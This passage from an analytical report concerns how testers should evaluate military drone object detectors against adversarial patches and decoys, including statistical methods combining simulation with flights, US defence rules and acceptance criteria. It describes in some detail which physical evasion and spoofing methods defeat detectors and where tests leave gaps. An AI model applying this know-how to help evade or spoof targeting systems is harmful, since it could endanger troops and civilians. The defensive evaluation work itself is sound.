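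In an invented example, the attack works in 5 of 50 real flights, or 10%. The simulator gives 22% for those 50 flights and 20% for 1,000 others, so the 50 flights seem to have been slightly easier for the attacker than average. With λ = 1, the estimate drops to 10 + 20 − 22 = 8%. The simulator's rate for the 50 flights was about twice the real rate, but this error cancels because it affects both simulator rates and one is subtracted from the other.

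The gain depends on the correlation ρ between real and simulated results in matched runs. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with the best weight the variance is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{N}{N+n}\rho^2\right)\text{Var}(y)$$

With unlimited simulation, 50 real flights are then worth the following number of flights without it:

| Correlation | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
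|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent flights | 51 | 55 | 67 | 98 | 263 |

Real tests show that simulation helps more when its results correlate closely with physical ones. Luo and colleagues estimated how close a self-driving car came to other vehicles at intersections. With 138 real drives, each paired with a simulated copy, and 781 more simulated drives, they matched the precision of 807 real drives. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995 because the simulator had rebuilt the same recorded scenes. For a walking robot's speed errors, the correlation was 0.07, and 400 extra simulated runs cut the variance by only 0.3%.

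Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) found smaller gains in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. They had robot arms pick up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and simulated up to 2,100 more. With 60 paired trials, a correlation of 0.72 between real and simulated results reduced the number of real trials needed by over a quarter, and a correlation of 0.59 reduced it by over a fifth. A correlation of −0.05 gave no reduction. Adding more simulations helped only up to a point, because the estimate can be no more precise than the correction from the 60 pairs.

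A correlation near 0.995 between simulated and physical results seems very unlikely for attacks on detectors. A simulator can reproduce the distance to the next car, which depends mostly on the cars' positions. But whether a patch pushes a detection score below the threshold depends on ink, glare and focus, which are harder to simulate.

### When the combination fails

The first danger is a small number of independent units. The best weight depends on the correlation, which the testers have to estimate from the same few flights. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated when this does more harm than good. For results that follow a bell curve, and with unlimited simulation, the correlation has to exceed

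$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}$$

or the combined estimate is worse than the real flights alone. For 21 independent pairs the threshold is 0.23, and for seven poses it is 0.45. For three vehicles it is 1, which no simulator can beat. Yes-or-no results have different thresholds, but the lesson is similar. Mani and colleagues also found that estimating the weight and the error from the same data tends to give intervals that are too narrow.

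The formula also fails in the case that opened this section, where the attack never succeeds in a real flight. The real results then don't vary, so their estimated correlation with the simulator is undefined and the tuned weight is zero. The formula returns zero successes with an apparent error of zero. Testers still have to use the upper bound from the real flights alone, 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, and the thousands of simulated runs do nothing to tighten it.

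The flights must also be a random sample of the conditions. Badithela and colleagues chose their real trials at random for this reason. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a robotics study that rebuilds its scenes with Gaussian splatting, does the same. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that real testing tends to favour "interesting" cases. A tester who flies mainly the likely cells would have to apply the correction separately to the likely and unlikely groups, then weight the two results as in the 17% example.

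Even when the method is applied properly, the result is an average, so it doesn't show performance at the worst range or angle. Luo and colleagues leave such measures to later work. Methods also differ in what their intervals guarantee. Badithela and colleagues use intervals that hold for any sample size, whereas the usual control-variate interval relies on an estimated variance. In their tests, which used one simulator in place of the real world, the control-variate interval missed the true value more often as they added simulated runs.

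Finally, testers will want to tune the simulator once they have seen the flights, for example by adjusting the glare until it matches. If they do, they need different flights to calculate the correction. A simulator tuned to 50 flights will agree with those 50 better than with the next 50, so a correction calculated from the same 50 will be too small.

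## Which results should count for acceptance

With enough independent runs, a tester can put a limit on how often an attack works. But results from different settings may still conflict. For example, a pattern may defeat the detector in stored images, barely work in a simulator and fail outdoors. US rules require testing against an active opponent, but they let testers and officials decide how to weigh such results.

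### What US rules require

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires tests that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". In the 2012 version, the sentence ended at "adversaries". Scharre (2023), an analyst at the think tank CNAS, points out that the 2012 version also used "ensure" instead of "provide sufficient confidence", and calls the new wording a softer requirement. The current directive's separate section on testing still uses "ensure" and does not limit the countermeasures.

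The directive does not define "practicable". The word plainly excludes the 48-metre patch that worked in satellite pictures and includes paint, nets and a printed sheet on a roof. A pattern that requires stolen model weights is a less clear case, so the authority should decide before testing starts whether its opponent could get the weights.

Decoys and spoofing are among the causes of failure that the directive lists, so a test plan without decoys is incomplete. The directive also defines reducing failures mainly as reducing unintended engagements, in which a weapon hits people or objects its commanders did not mean to attack. Most published patch trials measure missed vehicles instead. A missed tank is also a failure, but the directive gives at least as much reason to test for false targets.

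The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons covers only armed systems, so it doesn't apply to a detector on an unarmed surveillance drone. Certain autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs a new review if the countermeasures expected against it differ substantially from those the officials considered before. Testers must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the software with new data, which matters if an opponent repaints its trucks to evade a detector. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

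These rules may already have changed. In June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline fell on 3 September, so anyone relying on the 2023 text may need to check for a newer one. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle.

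A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, concerned about harm to US troops and allies, asked the defense secretary how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that "compresses" testing (Gallego 2026). In a passage that DefenseScoop quotes, he warns that foreign opponents could manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths, and that the United States could lose access to bases abroad as a result. An opponent with that aim would want the detector to report a false target, and a test of whether trucks can be hidden from the detector would not reveal that weakness.

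The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets more detailed rules for AI-enabled systems, with or without weapons. It governs operational testing, which checks a system under realistic conditions, and live-fire testing, which examines survivability and lethality. Live-fire tests must include evasion, which the manual defines broadly enough to cover a pasted patch, a printed sheet and a plywood tank. Testers must evaluate the model together with the rest of the system and its operators. They also need test data that the developers never see, including examples unlike the training data.

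The manual also makes white-box testing easier. Programme managers must give testers the training data and the model's technical specifications, and test organisations are to help write contracts that provide access to the trained weights. Government testers should therefore rarely have to attack a substitute model and hope that the result transfers to the real one.

Neither the directive nor the manual distinguishes digital from physical attack results. The manual does require test plans to state which data are real and which are synthetic, but testers could label a photograph of a real truck with a digitally added patch either way, as real because a camera took the picture or as synthetic because the patch was never on the truck. An authority can avoid this ambiguity by asking what was physically in front of the camera.

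Such a rule would fit well in the Pentagon's guidebooks. Manuals set out what testers must do and guidebooks explain how to do it, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and a Department of Defense (2025) guidebook on autonomous systems both cover tests during development.

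The National Academies' study for the Air Force, which predates the manual, came closer to drawing the distinction. Its committee considered cyber access the most likely route to an AI component, but warned that camouflage, concealment and deception can work even against a system with strong cyber defences. It wanted red teams to look for such attacks and testers to check the system against whatever they found. This sorts attacks by the access they require, but an authority still has to decide how far results from a patch pasted into an image apply to a printed patch.

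### Digital results as a cautious worst case

The cheapest acceptance rule would have the authority accept a detector if it withstood white-box attacks on stored images and reject it otherwise. This rule rests on the view, shared by Woo and Lee and by Zhang and colleagues, that such attacks are the worst a defender could face. Neither team proposes an acceptance rule, and Zhang and colleagues draw a much more reassuring conclusion about the real threat.

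The best argument for the rule is that attackers improve. A detector may stay in service for years, and a pattern that fails outdoors today may work once someone finds better ink or a better optimiser. The National Academies' committee expected attacks on AI to evolve quickly, as attacks on computer networks did in the early 2000s. A digital test gives early warning of a weakness that nobody can yet exploit with paper or paint.

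A successful digital attack, though, is too weak a reason to reject a detector. An attacker who can use a new patch for every picture, with no limit on its colours, may defeat every detector on offer. The authority would then have to reject them all, even if one of them would find more trucks in the field than tired analysts do. It could instead choose the detector with the best digital score, but the detectors' ranking could change outdoors, as the ranking of the strips and the roof patch did.

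A failed digital attack is an even weaker reason to accept a detector, because the optimiser may have worked badly and the test contains no decoys, nets or unfamiliar paint.

The rule makes most sense for an intruder who can alter the image stream, because the test then closely matches the attack. But the test covers only part of what such an intruder could do. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Labs in the United States write that once an attacker has cyber access, attacking the software around a model is often more practical than calculating adversarial patterns. They describe intruders who slow a system down, flood it with false detections or change the model's weights. A detector that resisted every pasted patch would therefore still need a separate cyber test.

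### Physical results only

Under the opposite rule, an attack counts only once someone has made it work with real objects in front of the system's own camera. The strongest case for this rule comes from the RAND study by Zhang and colleagues, although the study does not propose it.

Zhang and colleagues imagine a US force searching for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, radar and radio receivers. Software combines their data, and people check the results. The enemy would have to break into US networks to change the pixels in the camera images, and with that access it could do far more destructive things. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that the enemy has to change physical objects or signals instead. It needs to know a good deal about the model, make a pattern that survives outdoors, and deal with the other sensors too. Ordinary concealment avoids much of this work. They conclude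 that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies.

Others share some of these doubts. Smith and Ingram write that academic attacks on AI are often removed from operational conditions and may fail in real situations. They cite two works for this, one of which is the RAND study, so their view is only partly independent of it. CNAS (2025) adds more generally that technical measures of a module may not correlate directly with the system's performance in operations.

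If simpler methods work better, an authority has a reason to test those methods, but not to test less. The money saved on optimised patches should go to testing nets, tarpaulins, mud and dummies. Zhang and colleagues similarly advise the Pentagon to judge its models by how an opponent could feasibly influence them, and to estimate what each attack would cost.

The researchers acknowledge that they tried only a few of the endless combinations of detectors and attacks, so their evidence is narrower than their conclusion. In their digital test on a small classifier, they judged that even an attacker with no inside knowledge did enough damage to disrupt operations. Their reassurance therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to deliver an attack physically, but their desert trial used patches designed at the wrong size for the camera.

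Zhang and colleagues also excluded decoys, citing limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference. They do mention that decoys could cause enough false detections to waste the operators' time until the force had to ignore the AI system. The finding of lower risk thus covers hidden targets but not false ones, which are the kind of error behind most unintended engagements.

Zhang and colleagues partly answer the argument that attackers improve. In the Second World War, each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radar and radio, and the side that reacted faster gained an advantage. They expect the same of AI. Once a force has noticed an attack, updating the model against that particular pattern is often trivial. They estimate that the software update takes hours, developing countermeasures takes days to weeks, and training personnel takes weeks. But how long it takes to notice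 the attack depends on luck and on how often someone checks the system's output. A truck that the detector misses produces no alert, so this first step could take longer than all the others.

If the authority counts only attacks that have succeeded in physical tests, a detector that has never been flown against an attack looks as safe as one that has withstood attacks on 300 flights, because neither has a physical failure on record. A developer can then improve its chances of acceptance by paying for fewer flights. A physical-only rule works only if the authority also sets a minimum number of flights and the conditions they must cover.

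### When combining sensors helps

Zhang and colleagues recommend combining data from different kinds of sensor, since a pattern that hides a truck from a camera may not hide it from radar. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining the data. Suppose a camera misses 40% of trucks with a printed sheet and a radar misses 20%, and a decoy fools the camera 70% of the time and the radar 30%. If the sensors' errors are independent, the results are as follows.

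| Rule for reporting a target | Real trucks missed | Decoys reported as trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 40% | 70% |
| Radar alone | 20% | 30% |
| Either sensor is enough | 8% | 79% |
| Both sensors must agree | 52% | 21% |

In this invented example, reporting a target whenever either sensor finds one works best against hiding but worst against decoys. Tests that use only hidden objects will favour this rule and miss its weakness against decoys. An authority should therefore test the combined system against both kinds of attack, using the rule that the system will follow in service.

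The errors may not be independent either. A net with metallic fibres could hide a truck from both the camera and the radar. If the camera misses every truck that the radar misses, the "either sensor" rule misses 20% of trucks instead of 8%. The benefit also disappears when only one sensor is working. A surveillance network may have radar and radio receivers, but a small attack drone that relies on one camera in its last few hundred metres has no other sensor to check the camera against.

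### Simulation anchored by flights

One compromise is to run most tests in a simulator and check the simulator against fewer flights. The Pentagon's manual is roughly in line with this. It treats simulation as a complement to live data and requires testers to show first that the simulation represents the system and its environment accurately enough. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) also points towards combining cheap, rough tests with expensive, realistic ones. It argues that many research methods for testing AI do not suit Pentagon purchases, because one organisation develops the system and another tests it.

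The approach answers the main complaint against physical trials, which is that they cover few conditions.

But the flights need to include at least one pattern that works outdoors. If the testers print ten patterns and all ten fail both outdoors and in the simulator, the results match, but they would also match if the simulator made every pattern too dull. The match would show that the simulator handles ordinary trucks correctly, but not whether it can predict a successful attack. Preferably, one pattern should work at 50 metres and fail at 200, so that the testers can check whether the simulated attack fades at about the same range.

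A simulator also contains only the attacks that someone has thought of. Before the war in Ukraine, few testers would have modelled a bomber with tyres on its wings. Testers have to get ideas for such attacks from red teams and wartime photographs.

Finally, simulated results may not hold after the system changes. Smith and Ingram explain that developers often shrink a model to run on a small device, for example by storing its weights as 8-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. This can slightly change the model's accuracy, and researchers have shown that an attacker can exploit the conversion itself. The manual therefore tells testers to consider the effects of this compression. If the simulated attacks used the full model on a developer's computer, the testers should repeat a sample of them on the version that the drone will carry.

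Of the three approaches, anchored simulation gets the most information from a limited number of flights, but its results should be trusted only near the conditions where flights have confirmed them.

### What each result supports

Much of the disagreement comes from treating successful and failed attacks as equally informative. One successful attack shows that a weakness exists, but a failed attack may mean only that the tester chose the wrong pattern, range or day.

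| Result | What an authority can conclude | What it needs next |
|---|---|---|
| Digital success | Some pattern of pixels defeats the model, and an intruder in the image stream might use it | For an attack with real objects, a physical test |
| Digital failure | Very little, unless the attack was strong and had full access to the model | Checks on the optimiser, and tests of paint and decoys |
| Simulated success | The attack may work at these ranges and angles | Flights where it worked best |
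| Simulated failure | The attack is unlikely to work where flights have confirmed the simulator | A random sample of flights in the other conditions |
| Physical success in realistic conditions | The detector has a defect in those conditions | The rate, and whether the rest of the system makes up for it |
| Physical failure | These patterns have a limited success rate in the conditions flown | Other patterns and conditions that an opponent could choose |
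| Report from a war | An opponent can and will use the method | A controlled trial of whether it works |

A successful physical attack should count most if it meets three conditions. The detector must have found the same vehicle in a matching run without the attack. The misses must be more frequent than chance would explain. If a detector misses 2% of plain trucks, two misses in 100 runs with a printed sheet are no evidence that the attack works. The attacker's advantages must also be plausible. A pattern tailored to one parking space and one camera position shows a defect that an opponent could exploit at a fixed checkpoint, but perhaps not on an open road.

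The authority also has to decide whether the defect matters for the detector's job. Failing to detect a truck for half a second might be decisive for a weapon on its final approach, but not for a drone that circles for ten minutes.

### A hypothetical detector with conflicting results

In a hypothetical example, a detector helps an analyst find canvas-covered trucks in video from an unarmed drone. The testers have the model's weights and use them to optimise a roof sheet against the detector.

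| Test | Result with the optimised sheet | Control sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Stored images | Hides 85% of trucks | Hides 10% |
| Simulator, 50–100 m | Hides 4% | Hides 2% |
| Flights, 50–100 m | Hides none in 60 runs | Hides none in 60 runs |

The flights covered 12 trucks, three printed designs and six days of clear or overcast weather. The detector found the truck in all 60 runs without a sheet.

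An authority that treats digital results as the worst case would reject this detector because of the 85% result. One that counts only physical results would accept it, and one that relies on anchored simulation would probably accept it too, because the estimated attack success rate is only a few per cent. An authority that assesses each result separately would give a more limited approval.

The digital result shows a real weakness if an intruder can access the video. The authority should ask for evidence from cyber testing that the drone protects its image stream. For a printed sheet, the 85% was a good reason to print the designs and test them in flight, which the testers have done.

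The simulator and flight results are compatible. If the true success rate were 4%, 60 independent runs would produce no successes about 9% of the time. But neither test included a pattern that worked well at these ranges, so the agreement is weak evidence that the simulator would identify a more effective one.

If the runs are independent, the 60 failures put an upper limit of 4.9% on the sheets' average success rate in the conditions flown. The limit rises to 22% for trucks in general, based on the 12 vehicles, to 39% for clear or overcast days in general, based on the six days, and to 63% for other designs made in the same way, based on the three printed ones. The flights give no evidence about fog, longer ranges, decoys or a pattern covering the whole canvas.

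Before deciding, the testers should find out what weakened the attack. Suppose that in the simulator the sheet still hides 80% of trucks at 10 metres with perfect colours, and 75% with the printer's colours, but only 4% at 50 to 100 metres. Distance then causes most of the loss. An opponent could respond with a larger, coarser pattern across the truck's cover, so the testers should print that next. If the colours cause most of the loss, they should try better inks and paints instead.

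On this evidence, the authority could reasonably approve the detector for daytime searches at 50 to 100 metres in clear or overcast weather, provided that an analyst watches the video and the image stream is protected. It should postpone approval for fog and longer ranges until flight tests cover those conditions. It should not approve the same detector for a weapon that chooses its own targets, because none of the tests measured how often such a weapon would strike a decoy or a civilian vehicle.

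If a later trial with the larger pattern hid the truck in 20 of 60 runs, the earlier 60 failures would not offset that result, because they involved a different pattern. The trial would have demonstrated a defect, and the authority would need to fix it or restrict the detector's use.

### What a test report has to contain

An authority can use a result only if the report shows how the testers obtained it. Some omissions weaken a result, while others make it unusable for a particular decision.

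- The clean detection rate, measured on the same vehicles and in the same conditions as the attack.
- The results for a size-matched control, given separately as well as subtracted.
- The range, angle, light and weather of every run, including the runs in which nothing happened, with the camera and its software version. The report should state which conditions the testers planned but did not fly.
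- What the attacker knew and could do. This includes access to the weights, the training pictures and the site, the substitute model if there was one, and the number of pictures that each pattern had to work on. For a failed attack, the report also needs evidence that the optimiser was working, such as a success against another detector.
- The number of independent vehicles, days and printed designs, as well as the number of runs or frames. A report that gives only frames can support a claim that a defect exists, but it cannot support an upper limit on the attack's success rate.
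- The result for the whole system, with the compressed model, the tracking software, any other sensors and the operator. If the model misses 30% of patched trucks and the analyst finds half of those by eye, the system misses 15%. If the analyst has stopped watching the parts of the screen without boxes, it still misses 30%. The manual requires testers to evaluate the people and the machine together, and they can do so here by giving analysts the recorded flights, with real trucks, patched trucks and decoys in random order, and counting what each analyst reports.
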